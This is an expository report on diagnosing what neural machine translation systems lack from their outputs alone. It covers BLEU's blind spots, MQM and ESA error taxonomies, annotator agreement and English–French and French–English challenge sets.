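# Diagnosing what a neural translation model lacks from its outputs alone

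## Translation models as black boxes

The earliest machine translation systems used dictionaries and hand-written grammatical rules to translate text from one natural language into another. From about 1990 researchers turned to statistical systems based on large collections of human translations, and neural networks replaced these in the second half of the 2010s. A neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers rather than readable rules, so a mistranslation can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

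Output-only diagnosis studies a translation system from outside, as a black box. A tester gives the system sentences, collects the translations, looks for recurring mistakes, and infers from them what knowledge of language the system lacks or fails to use. How much the outputs reveal depends a good deal on the system's internal design.

### From source sentence to translation

A neural translation model works on subword tokens, which range from single letters to whole common words. The usual way of making them, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that occur often in the training text. For example, *l* and *o* become *lo*, then *lo* and *w* become *low*. Because the merges depend only on frequency, the resulting subwords may not separate a stem from its ending. Vanmassenhove (2019), in *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical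 and Neural Machine Translation*, a doctoral thesis from Dublin City University, gives the example of *stormtroopers*, which was split into *stor*, *m*, *tro*, *op* and *ers*. The thesis also records Google Translate turning the English sentence "I trained." into French, Spanish and Dutch sentences meaning "It rained." Vanmassenhove assumed that the subwords caused the error (*trained* ends in *rained*), but could not inspect Google's system to check.

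Next, the part of the network known as the encoder converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjusts that vector to the rest of the sentence. In a sentence about "the human race", the word *human* helps to fix the vector for *race*, which could otherwise be a running race. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the whole source sentence and the tokens it has already produced. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a complete translation y₁ … yₘ:

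P(target | source) = P(y₁ | source) × P(y₂ | y₁, source) × … × P(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, source)

There are too many possible translations to score them all, so a search procedure looks for a good one. Dedicated translation models commonly use beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and drops the others. The user receives only the top-ranked translation. If it is wrong, the user can't tell from the text whether the right one was a close second, was given almost no probability by the model, or was dropped early in the search.

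Training adjusts the network's parameters to make human translations more probable. In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) trained an English–French model with 172 million parameters on 12.1 million sentence pairs. Nobody labelled the subjects and verbs, so any grammar the model learned came from the pairs.

### Phrase-based systems and prompted language models

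Phrase-based systems, which dominated before neural ones, are much easier to picture. Such a system stores a huge table of phrase pairs with their probabilities. A "phrase" is any run of consecutive words, whether or not it is a grammatical unit. To translate, the system cuts the source sentence into phrases, looks up their counterparts and puts them in order. In the classic formulation, a system translating a French sentence F looks for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). The first factor comes from translated texts and favours faithfulness. The second favours fluency and comes from a language model, here just a table of how often short word sequences occur in English. The phrase-based systems that Isabelle and colleagues built for comparison had 516 million phrase pairs of at most seven words each, and their language models used sequences of up to five words.

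Today's general-purpose language models differ from both. Such a model has learned to predict the next token in text of all kinds, most of it not translation. The user gives it an instruction and the source text, and the model continues from there one token at a time, as a decoder does. In this report, "neural translation model" covers both prompted and dedicated models, but testers have to remember that a prompted model's input includes the instruction. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, whose shared task compares systems from many groups, considered testing whether systems follow requests to use formal or informal address, use particular glossaries or imitate slang. It told participants that it would count failure to follow such instructions as an error.

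A model's settings also affect its output. Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Hy-MT3*, the Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026) measured Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a large Chinese model, at an average of 86.0 out of 100 on general translation without this "thinking mode" and 92.1 with it. The system under test may also be more than a single model. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model for refinements to produce a series of candidate translations, then prompted language models to compare the candidates in pairs and vote. An error in the final translation could come from the candidates or from the vote.

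### Outputs, scores and internals

With output access, the tester can only submit text and read the translation. With score access, the tester can also supply a translation and obtain the probability that the model gives it, and so check whether a correct sentence was at least more probable than a faulty one. With internal access, the tester has the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while translating. Vanmassenhove describes a 2016 study by Shi and colleagues that needed internal access. They took the vectors that an encoder had computed for a set of sentences and trained a simple classifier to predict the sentences' syntactic labels from the vectors alone. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors must contain some syntactic information.

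Most people who want to examine a translation system have only its outputs. Google did not publish the network behind its translation service, so Isabelle and colleagues tested it by downloading its translations in December 2016. This is also common in large comparisons. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems, and for 24 of them the organisers collected the translations from language models and online providers. Many strong models now have downloadable weights, and Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced that the following year's benchmarking of language models would concentrate on those. But GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and the commercial translation services in the Tencent comparison remain closed. Even when a system is open, its outputs are useful for comparing it with systems of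 a different design. A phrase table and a neural network have no internal parts in common, but both produce French sentences.

Another drawback of a closed service is that it changes without notice, so a diagnosis of it needs a date. In April 2017 Vanmassenhove gave Google Translate the sentence "Somebody was shooting bullets and we saw her duck." The French, Spanish and Dutch translations all treated *duck* as the bird. By June 2019 the Spanish and Dutch translations had the verb, but the French still had "son canard".

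### Some terms from linguistics

In the duck example, one English word form has several meanings. When the meanings are related, linguists call this *polysemy*. For example, people and machines both "work" in English, but French uses *travailler* for people and usually *fonctionner* for machines. An *idiom* is an expression whose meaning does not follow from its words. "He kicked the bucket" becomes "Il a cassé sa pipe" in French, literally "he broke his pipe", and a word-for-word translation of the English would puzzle the reader.

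The remaining terms concern grammar. *Agreement* is the matching of one word's form to another's, such as a verb's ending to its subject. English uses *see* after *I*, *you*, *we* and *they*, but French uses *vois*, *voyons*, *voyez* or *voient* depending on the subject, so "we see" must become "nous voyons". *Grammatical gender* sorts French and Spanish nouns into masculine and feminine, and adjectives change form to match, including adjectives that describe the speaker. In French, a man says "Je suis heureux" for "I am happy", and a woman says "Je suis heureuse".

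*Tense* places an event in time, while *aspect* is whether the speaker presents it as a completed whole or as still going on. English often doesn't specify aspect. In Spanish, "He made dinner" can be "Hizo la comida", which presents the dinner as finished, or "Hacía la comida", which presents him as still making it. Both Spanish verbs are in the past tense, and a translator has to use the surrounding words to choose between them.

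### What an average score hides

For two decades the standard way to judge a translation system was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed as a cheap stand-in for human judges. It measures overlap with one or more human reference translations. For single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, it computes the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in a reference, with a cap on repeats: "the the the the the the the", set against "The cat is on the mat", gets 2/7 for single words and not 7/7. With p₁ to p₄ for these four shares over the whole test set, c for the total length of the machine's output and r for that of the closest references,

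BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The result lies between 0 and 1, though people usually multiply it by 100. Its absolute size means little. In the original paper one human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

Papineni and colleagues said that BLEU had to match human judgment only on average over a test corpus, and that scores for individual sentences would often be off. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed how far off they could be. If a translation is cut at every point where two neighbouring words do not match a reference, the pieces can be shuffled without losing any matches. A translation of k words with b matching pairs therefore has at least (k − b)! orderings that score no worse.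 Their example has 18 words and 10 matching pairs, which gives at least 40,320 orderings, most of them gibberish.

For diagnosis the more serious trouble is that BLEU treats all mismatches alike. Suppose a woman is speaking and the reference is "Je suis heureuse". The outputs "Je suis heureux" and "Je suis contente" each match two words out of three and one pair out of two, so their scores are identical. One has the wrong gender and the other is a perfectly good synonym. (Exact matching has some use, all the same. Vanmassenhove kept BLEU partly because it does register a wrong ending, which was often the very thing the thesis was about.)

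Isabelle and colleagues measured what BLEU misses. Besides computing BLEU on ordinary news text, they had people check how systems translated 108 short English sentences, each built around one known difficulty, a kind of test that King and Falkedal had discussed as early as 1990. Their better phrase-based system and their neural system had nearly the same BLEU scores, 36.5 and 36.9, but the phrase-based system got 32% of the difficult sentences right and the neural system 53%. Giving the phrase-based system more French text to learn from had raised its BLEU from 34.2 to 36.5, but its success on the difficult sentences by only one percentage point.

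Better metrics than BLEU now exist. *Hy-MT3* reports correlations with human judgments from the 2026 conference. For ranking whole systems, spBLEU, a version of BLEU that works on subwords, reached 0.885, compared with 0.92 for the best language-model judges. The gap was wider on individual segments, at 0.566 against 0.744. So BLEU is weakest on single passages, which is where a diagnosis has to start. Even metrics trained on human ratings have lost favour, and *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, replaced them with a language-model judge. But a better judge does not help much if all its verdicts are averaged into one score. The Tencent team, which also reports many averages, complained that it is hard to tell from overall scores where strong models fail.

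### The question, and why neural systems made it harder

In a thesis with experiments on verb agreement, aspect and speaker gender, among other topics, Vanmassenhove asked "what type of (necessary) linguistic knowledge is lacking" in systems that learn from data, and how to supply it. Vanmassenhove also asked which information is too difficult for such systems to extract by themselves, for instance because it requires deeper understanding or context from outside the text. Information missing from the text is a different problem from information a system fails to use. Training cannot teach a system to find the speaker's gender in "I am happy", because the sentence does not contain it. The clues to the aspect of "made" may be in the surrounding sentence, but a system may still fail to use them. Vanmassenhove proposed starting with the outputs and looking for recurring problems.

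One can infer much of what a phrase-based system lacks from its design. For example, in translating "The keys to my grandmother's old wooden cabinet worked" into French, the verb must be plural, *fonctionnaient*, to agree with *clés* ("keys"), but English *worked* doesn't indicate number. In "Les clés de la vieille armoire en bois de ma grand-mère fonctionnaient", a language model with a five-word window can use only "bois de ma grand-mère" as context for the verb, and both nouns there are singular. A phrase pair limited to seven words is also too short to include both *keys* and *worked*. A baseline system of this type therefore cannot connect the two words, however much text it learns from, and anyone who knows its limits can predict the mistake before seeing any translations.

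The same reasoning doesn't work for a neural model, because at every step its decoder can draw on the entire source sentence and everything it has produced so far. *Keys* is therefore available when the decoder chooses the verb ending, so the length of the context does not explain a wrong ending. Perhaps the plural form was rare in the training data, or the model learned the rule for only some sentences, or the search went wrong. Isabelle and colleagues noted in 2017 that it had usually been clear what went wrong in older systems and why, but that both were harder to establish with neural ones.

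## Error taxonomies: labelling the faults in real translations

Nobody can predict a neural model's likely mistakes from its design, so the tester has to collect them. The obvious way is to have the model translate ordinary texts and ask people who know both languages to mark every error. These annotators choose each error's type from a fixed list, called an error taxonomy. The tester can then count the errors and see which types recur, which would be hard with only written comments.

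### Marking, typing and weighing errors

The best-known taxonomy is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of two EU research projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. It is a large hierarchy from which users take the branches they need. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues chose a set of branches for general-purpose translation, and their version became a standard at the WMT conference.

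| Branch | Main error types |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Fluency | grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency |
| Terminology | inappropriate or inconsistent terms |
| Style | awkward wording |
| Locale | wrong format for names, currencies or addresses |
| Non-translation | the whole segment is too garbled to analyse |

An annotator sees the source and the translation in the context of the whole document, and works through it one segment (usually a sentence) at a time:

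1. Highlight the words at fault.
2. Choose a type from the list.
3. Choose a severity: *major* for a real translation or grammar error, *minor* for a smaller imperfection, *neutral* for a matter of taste.
4. Go on to the next fault, up to five per segment. If there are more, keep the five worst.

Annotators label the errors, and a formula then scores the translation by adding up penalty points. A major error adds 5 points, a minor one 1 and a neutral one 0. However, a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a non-translation adds 25. A segment's score is the average of its annotators' totals and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25.

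Suppose the French source is "Ma grand-mère a cassé sa pipe en mars, et ses deux maisons sont vides." The speaker's grandmother has died, and her two houses are empty. A system produces "My grandmother broke her pipe in March and her two house are empty." One annotator marks three faults:

| Words at fault | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke her pipe | Accuracy: mistranslation | major | 5 |
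| house | Fluency: grammar | minor | 1 |
| March and (no comma) | Fluency: punctuation | minor | 0.1 |

That makes 6.1 points. A second annotator marks the same three places but rates "two house" as a major error, for a total of 10.1. The segment's score is the average of the two totals, 8.1.

The choice of weights had little to do with diagnosis. The MQM standard recommended 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it separated the systems well while keeping their ranking stable when they resampled the data. Someone who wants to know what a system lacks would do better to start with the counts for each error type than with the points.

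Error Span Annotation (ESA), a newer method that WMT also uses, does not record error types. Annotators mark each faulty span and its severity, then use these marks to guide an overall score between 0 and 100. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, cite an average of about 68 seconds per segment for ESA on English–Russian at WMT in 2025. Their own professional linguists, who followed a more detailed procedure with error types and five levels of severity, took a median of 14 minutes.

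ESA may well be the better choice for ranking systems, but it loses much of the information needed for diagnosis. "Broke her pipe" and "house" become two highlighted stretches of text, and if a system has failed on 40 idioms and 40 plurals, the tester has to reread all 80 highlights to find out that there are two problems. Rereading also can't recover the faults that hurried annotators overlook. In the translations that Popov and colleagues studied, the ESA annotators from WMT had found only 12% of the spans that the linguists marked. Some of that gap arose because the linguists were told to mark trivial faults too, but even for severe errors the figure was only 27%.

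### What a profile adds to a total

In the English–German half of the study by Freitag and colleagues, the machine translations averaged 2.41 error points per segment and the human ones 0.83. The machine translations came from 2020 news systems, so the gap is out of date. Mistranslation accounted for 1.29 of the machines' 2.41 points. Punctuation made up a fifth of all the errors that annotators marked, but less than 2% of the machines' points. The machines did better than the humans in one category, additions, with 0.03 points against 0.07. Freitag and colleagues suspect that human translators add words to make a text flow.

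An error profile can also show how systems differ, while a total only ranks them. Tohoku University's system had a better total than eTranslation, the European Commission's system (2.02 against 2.33, where lower is better). eTranslation wrote slightly better German, with 0.25 points for fluency against 0.30, but got more of the content wrong, with 1.48 points for accuracy against 1.19.

The contrast is much sharper in a study from October 2026. R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, had 19 models translate idioms, metaphors and proverbs from Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco, into English. A language-model judge rated how well the translations kept the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. For expressions inside a sentence, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 3.82. Atlas-Chat-9B, a mid-sized Arabic-centred model,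 got 2.76, and the small jais-family-590m got 1.23. From these averages one would think that the three models differ only in how good they are. R'baiti and colleagues then labelled 100 translations from each model by hand:

| Label | GPT-4.1 | Atlas-Chat-9B | jais-family-590m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 34 | 3 |
| Literal translation | 43 | 41 | 18 |
| Shift of meaning | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 0 | 0 | 59 |
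| Omission | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 5 | 13 |

A translation could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100. If no correct translation also had an error label, all 43 of GPT-4.1's faulty translations were literal. The small model mostly hallucinated, meaning that it produced content unrelated to the source. For example, a Darija expression about putting a stick in the wheel means that someone is blocking things, but the small model translated it as "Put your stick in your garden". Sometimes it replied to the sentence or explained it instead of translating. Teaching this model more idioms would be a waste of effort because it often fails to translate the sentence at all. For GPT-4.1, figurative meaning is at least the right area to investigate.

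### Categories derived from corrections and references

Labelling errors by hand is slow, so in the first years of neural translation researchers looked for ways to derive error types automatically. In *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016) used post-edits, which are professional translators' corrections of the systems' own output, for English talks translated into German. They labelled each error by comparing the output with its correction. If the translator had changed only a word's ending, it was a morphology error. If the translator had replaced the word, it was a lexical error, and if the translator had moved it, a word-order error.

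The neural system made 19% fewer morphology errors than the best phrase-based system in that category, 17% fewer lexical errors and 50% fewer word-order errors. It made 70% fewer errors in placing verbs, which German often puts at the end of the clause. Its quality fell faster than the older systems' as sentences got longer, but remained higher.

Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2017), in *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation for 9 Language Directions*, compared the outputs with independent reference translations rather than post-edits. They too found better word endings and word order in the neural output, but the phrase-based systems did better on sentences of more than about 40 words. Both papers tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and which the field gave up soon afterwards, so their findings about length don't apply to current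 models.

The change from post-edits to references matters because many differences between a reference and the system's output are just other ways of saying the same thing. The writer of the reference never saw the output. A post-editor starts from it, so each change in a post-edit is one that a professional thought necessary.

In *Benchmarking Arabic–Russian Machine Translation*, Arabov (2026) took the 50 translations with the lowest BLEU scores from each of seven dedicated translation models and sorted them by mechanical rules. Outputs less than 30% of the reference's length were "too short", and those more than twice its length were "too long". Another rule covered repetition. Outputs were labelled "low overlap" if their character-level Jaccard similarity to the reference was below 0.2. (Jaccard similarity is the number of items two texts share, divided by the number of distinct items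 in the two combined.) For six of the seven models, 84% to 96% of the worst translations were "low overlap", and Arabov calls low lexical overlap the dominant failure mode.

Low overlap with the reference is not a failure mode, because the rule, like BLEU, can't tell a good paraphrase from a wrong translation. The result is also close to inevitable, since the outputs were selected for low BLEU, which itself measures overlap with the reference. Arabov concedes that with a single reference the method penalises valid paraphrases, and describes the language models in the study as writing fluent Russian with synonyms that the reference doesn't contain.

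A simple way to test any proposed category is to give an annotator the source and the translation, without a reference, and see whether they can point to what is wrong and say what would fix it. They can do this for an omission or a literally translated idiom, but "low overlap" gives them nothing to point to. "Too short" is crude but does fairly well, and here it revealed that a small model, mT5-small, produced fragments for 48% of the full test set.

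### Errors that automatic metrics miss

Picking the worst-scoring outputs has another drawback. If the metric doesn't detect some kind of error, the annotators won't see translations with that error.

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, measured how blind the metrics of the time were. ACES is a collection of 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, covering 68 phenomena, nearly all from the accuracy branch of MQM. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. For each phenomenon,

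τ = (passes − failures) / (passes + failures)

so a metric that is always right gets 1, one that is always wrong gets −1, and one that is right half the time gets 0.

In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". The good translation is "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though". The incorrect one matches the reference word for word except for "Garza" in place of "Madonna", so any metric that counts matching words will score it higher than the good translation.

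BLEU averaged −0.30 on mistranslations. On undertranslation, where a word is too general ("vehicle" for "car"), it averaged −0.86, meaning it was right about 7% of the time. The low score is partly by design, since the incorrect version was again the reference with one noun changed. COMET-22, a neural metric trained on human ratings, did far better, averaging 0.55 on mistranslations and 0.54 on undertranslation. Across 24 metrics, omissions were fairly easy to detect (0.71 on average), while additions were much harder (0.29).

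Metrics that use a reference also tended to make little use of the source. A German sentence might state that the manager fired a female baker, while the English reference has only "the baker". The metric should then score "the female baker" above "the male baker", but only the German shows which is correct. On ambiguities like this one, none of the seven reference-based metrics averaged above 0.33, while the best metric without a reference reached 0.67.

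All these metrics date from 2022 or earlier, and many evaluations now use language-model judges instead. But BLEU hasn't changed, and people still use it to decide which translations to look at, as in the Arabic–Russian study.

### How far annotators agree

An error profile is only as reliable as the annotators' agreement on what counts as an error. Popov and colleagues found limited agreement among three professional linguists who independently annotated each of 600 English–Russian translations. The researchers scored the third linguist's annotations against each of the other two linguists', treating each in turn as correct. A single overlapping character counted as a match. On average, the third linguist found 46.8% of the errors that a colleague had marked (recall), and 44.3% of the third linguist's own marks matched one of the colleague's (precision). The harmonic mean of the two, or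 F1, was 45.5.

So two trained people mostly mark different things in the same translation. These translations were good and their faults were largely small matters of phrasing. For severe errors, agreement rose to 65%. Second annotators in other language pairs did no better overall, with an F1 of 43 for Chinese–English and 36 for English–German, both using MQM, and 17 for English–Chinese using ESA.

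Those figures cover only where the errors are, and annotators also differ over types. Of the six English–German annotators in Freitag and colleagues' study, one often used the label "awkward style" and another hardly ever did. In Chinese–English, the fluency points annotators gave ranged from 0.33 to 1.13 per segment, although they all had a similar mix of systems. An error profile from a single annotator therefore partly reflects that annotator's habits. Comparisons between systems are safer than absolute figures, provided the same people annotate the same texts for each system.

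Language models can now label translation errors too. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), an early attempt, had a model list the errors and then applied the weights of Freitag and colleagues. In the experiments of Popov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with short instructions and two carefully chosen examples reached an F1 of 48.7 against the linguists' labels. Merging the reports of three different models raised this to 52.1, and the merged reports included 82% of the severe errors. Labelling 10,000 segments costs about $1,720 with the merged version and about $48,920 with one pass by a professional.

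Both scores are above the 45.5 that the linguists reached among themselves. The models' marks therefore coincide with a given linguist's slightly more often than another linguist's do, though this doesn't make the models better linguists. The human experts were still ahead at telling which of two translations was better, at 75% against 69%. The choice of model also matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per segment where the experts marked about 5, and its F1 was 25.

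Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found a similar spread in translations of exam-style questions into nine European languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55 and LLaMA-4 only 0.13 when compared with professional annotators under a stricter matching rule. Each language had only one professional annotator, so we don't know how well a second human would have done.

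Some of the disagreement is only about where an error starts and ends, which hardly matters when counting error types. Thellmann and colleagues also tested models on a cleaned-up version of ACES in which the exact position of each error is known. When they accepted marks that ran up to three tokens past the error on either side, Mistral-Large's F1 on accuracy errors rose from 0.34 to 0.60, because the model had often found the error but marked its boundaries wrongly.

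### Why a label is not a cause

Even if the annotators agree perfectly and "mistranslation" is the largest category, they have shown only that those outputs differ in meaning from the source, not why the system produced them.

Mistranslation covers about two thirds of the examples in ACES, including wrong names, misassigned pronouns, idioms translated literally, unconverted units and "because" in place of "since". No single gap in a system's knowledge could produce all of these errors.

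Narrower labels are better, but they still don't establish what the model lacks. GPT-4.1 translated the expression about the stick in the wheel literally, then added in brackets that the man was "causing trouble or creating obstacles". The label "literal translation" fits the first part, but the diagnosis "does not know the idiom" would be wrong, because the model also produced the meaning. When R'baiti and colleagues added six sample translations to the prompt, GPT-4.1's average for meaning in context rose from 3.82 to 4.28, even though they had removed every test sentence containing an expression from the samples. At least some of its literal translations probably resulted more from how it interpreted the task than from not knowing the idioms.

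Arabov attributes the fragments from mT5-small to the complexity of Arabic word forms in one place, and to the model's inability to connect distant words in another. It looks at least as likely that the model, after only 20,000 translation examples, was still filling gaps in text, the task it was originally trained on. Many of the fragments contained a placeholder token that mT5 models use in that task. All three explanations fit the label "too short", and the study tested none of them.

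Sometimes the fault is in the source text. Thellmann and colleagues give the example of an English exam question that says "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets". The German translation reproduces the error, and an annotator who knows some astronomy could easily mark it as a mistranslation. On average, 8% of the spans that their professional annotators marked overlapped with odd passages in the English.

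Finally, the error counts from a taxonomy don't show how many chances the system had to make each kind of error. A system that gets every idiom wrong will look fine on a set of news reports that contains only three idioms. Classifying the difficulties in the source text, or writing verification rules for each text, would supply the number of chances.

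## Challenge sets: sentences built to test one phenomenon

A challenge set is a small collection of source sentences, each written or chosen to test one phenomenon. Building the set, instead of using whatever texts are available, lets the tester decide in advance how many times the system has to translate each phenomenon.

### Origins

The idea dates from when translation systems used hand-written rules, and researchers called these collections test suites. In a typical item from King (1993), *Evaluation of MT software and methods*, the tester submits "John gives Mary a book" to find out whether a system can handle verbs like *give*, which take two objects. The nouns are simple so that nothing else is likely to go wrong.

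*Using Test Suites in Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (King and Falkedal, 1990) is the standard early reference. According to *Test Suites* (Balkan, 1994), King and Falkedal wanted "monolingual" suites of easily translated sentences to check how a system handles the source language, and "bilingual" suites for the places where two languages don't match. Balkan's example of a mismatch is *like*, whose subject and object swap when it is translated into French as *plaire*: "John likes Mary" becomes "Mary plaît à John".

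Although testers at that time could often see some of a system's rules, some worked from outputs alone. Balkan describes a 1990 suite for grammar checkers that labelled each item with the technology needed to handle it. For example, a checker that compares a verb only with the noun just before it will wrongly flag "John and Mary are", so a false alarm there reveals how the checker works.

Test suites then saw little use in translation research for over two decades. Burchardt, Macketanz and colleagues (2017) suspect in *A Linguistic Evaluation of Rule Based Phrase Based and Neural MT Engines* that researchers feared drawing conclusions about statistical systems, whose errors depend so much on the training data and settings. Isabelle and colleagues revived the method for neural systems in 2017 and called their collection a challenge set.

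### The English–French set

The challenge set tests divergences, places where two languages express the same content with different structures, so that a literal translation fails. It covers three classes of them.

*Morpho-syntactic* divergences arise when French must mark something on a word that English leaves unmarked. French verbs typically have more than 30 forms and English verbs four or five. In "He demanded that you leave immediately", *leave* has its ordinary form, but *demanded* requires the French verb to be in the subjunctive, *partiez*.

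*Lexico-syntactic* divergences come from particular words. *Miss* translates as *manquer à*, but the person missed becomes the subject, so "John misses Mary" is "Mary manque à John". A system that keeps the English order reverses the meaning. Verbs of movement also diverge, as when "Terry swam across the river" becomes "Terry a traversé la rivière à la nage", literally "Terry crossed the river by swimming".

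*Purely syntactic* divergences involve whole constructions. English can leave a preposition stranded at the end of a clause ("The girl whom he was dancing with is rich"), but French must move it forward with the pronoun, as in "La fille avec qui il dansait est riche". This class also includes the middle voice, which French tends to use for general statements. "Caviar is eaten with bread" becomes "Le caviar se mange avec du pain", literally "caviar eats itself with bread".

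The three classes contain 29, 41 and 38 of the 108 sentences, and divide into 26 smaller categories. All the words in the sentences and their reference translations occurred at least 100 times in the training text, apart from *spilt* (58 times) and the made-up verb in "John guitared his way to San Francisco". Rare vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain a failure. Isabelle and colleagues also left out cases where the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to translate it.

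Three bilingual native speakers of French judged the translations. For each sentence they saw a reference translation with the important words highlighted, the outputs of four unnamed systems in random order, and one yes-no question, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject. They had to ignore everything else. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the outputs overall, but for only 81% in the purely syntactic class.

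Such agreement depends on good instructions. *A Challenge Set for English-Swedish Machine Translation* reports a pilot for a similar set in which four people judged translations with very little guidance. They and Ahrenberg, who also judged the translations, all agreed on just 9 of 20 items.

Judging translations by hand is slow, but it tests what the system writes. The scores a system gives to two supplied sentences may not match what it would write itself, as Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) later confirmed in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*.

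### Results

The table gives the percentage of "yes" judgments for a phrase-based system, a neural system trained on the same text, and Google's neural system as of December 2016.

| Class | Phrase-based | Neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-syntactic | 16 | 72 | 65 |
| Lexico-syntactic | 42 | 52 | 62 |
| Purely syntactic | 33 | 40 | 75 |
| Overall | 31 | 53 | 68 |

The fourth system was the phrase-based one with extra French text. It had almost tied with the neural system on BLEU but scored 21 points lower on the challenge set. In October 2016, Isabelle and colleagues also tried 35 of their sentences on the phrase-based system Google was still using, and it got four right.

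These scores are out of date because both neural systems were recurrent networks, but the details still illustrate well what a challenge set can reveal.

The clearest success was agreement across distractors, where another noun stands between the subject and its verb. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the phrase-based system wrote the singular *aurait*, which matches *mère* ("mother"). For "The sudden noise in the upper rooms should have alerted us", it wrote the plural *auraient*, which matches *chambres* ("rooms"). In all three sentences of this category, its verb agreed with the nearest noun, as one would expect from a system that uses such a short stretch of context. Both neural systems got all three right.

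Google's neural system correctly translated all six sentences with stranded prepositions, while the in-house neural system got none right. Isabelle and colleagues took the gaps between these two systems as a sign that neural translation needs enormous amounts of data. Google did have between a hundred and a thousand times as much, but its network also had at least eight layers in both the encoder and the decoder, where the in-house system had one in each, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more data from that of more layers.

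The phrase-based system did best on idioms. It translated three of the six common ones correctly, while Google's neural system got two and the in-house neural system got none. For "the straw that broke the camel's back", the phrase-based system produced the equivalent French idiom, about the drop of water that makes a vase overflow, while both neural systems kept the straw and the camel.

### Incomplete generalisations and missed phenomena

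Isabelle and colleagues sorted the neural systems' failures into two groups. In an *incomplete generalisation*, the system handles many cases of a rule correctly but fails on another. Google's system handled most subjects joined by *and*, such as "My father and my mother", but failed on all three sentences that mixed grammatical persons. It wrote "Vous et lui pourrait", where "you and he" requires *pourriez*. It also correctly translated "I brushed my teeth" as "Je me suis brossé les dents", but left out the reflexive pronoun when it translated "You brushed your teeth" as "Tu as brossé les dents".

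The systems seemed to miss the other group of phenomena altogether. No system got a single sentence right for argument switching (*miss*), verbs of movement or the middle voice. Idioms also belong in this group, although Google's system got two right.

So do verbs like *promise*, even though all three systems in the table scored 25% in that category. In "She asked her brother not to be arrogant", the adjective describes the brother, so the French must be masculine. In the other three sentences, a woman promises something about herself, so the adjective must be feminine. All three systems used the masculine every time and therefore got one sentence in four right.

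A score of zero can also cover very different kinds of failure. Google's system translated "Mary sorely misses Jim" as "Mary manque cruellement à Jim", which is correct French but means that Jim misses Mary. The system chose the right verb and preposition but didn't swap the two names. On the middle voice, the in-house neural system translated "Champagne is drunk in a glass called a flute" with "Le champagne est ivre", which means that the champagne is intoxicated. But Google's "La soupe est consommée avec une grande cuillère" is a grammatical passive that any French reader would understand. It failed because a translation had to be both correct and natural to pass. A zero on the middle voice is therefore much less serious than a zero on *miss*.

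### The same approach from French into English

For *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*, Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) wrote 506 French sentences and submitted them to Google Translate and DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018. The table gives the overall success rates and the number of correct sentences in three categories that every system in the earlier study had failed.

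| | Google, Oct. | Google, Jan. | DeepL, Oct. | DeepL, Jan. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 506 sentences | 63.6% | 66.2% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Argument switch (5 sentences) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle voice (3) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Manner of movement (6) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The direction of translation had changed, so these results don't show that neural systems had learned all this within a year. Isabelle and Kuhn point out that a divergence may be hard in one direction and trivial in the other. A system translating *know* into French must choose between *savoir* and *connaître*, while both become *know* in English. The middle voice is similar. A French sentence with *se répare* marks the construction explicitly, and the ordinary English passive is a good translation. DeepL scored five out of five on argument switching, so it could turn "Mary manque beaucoup à John" into "John misses Mary a lot",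 but that doesn't show it would have produced the French from the English.

The two authors judged all 2,024 translations themselves, which they admit is not ideal, and published every verdict so that others could check.

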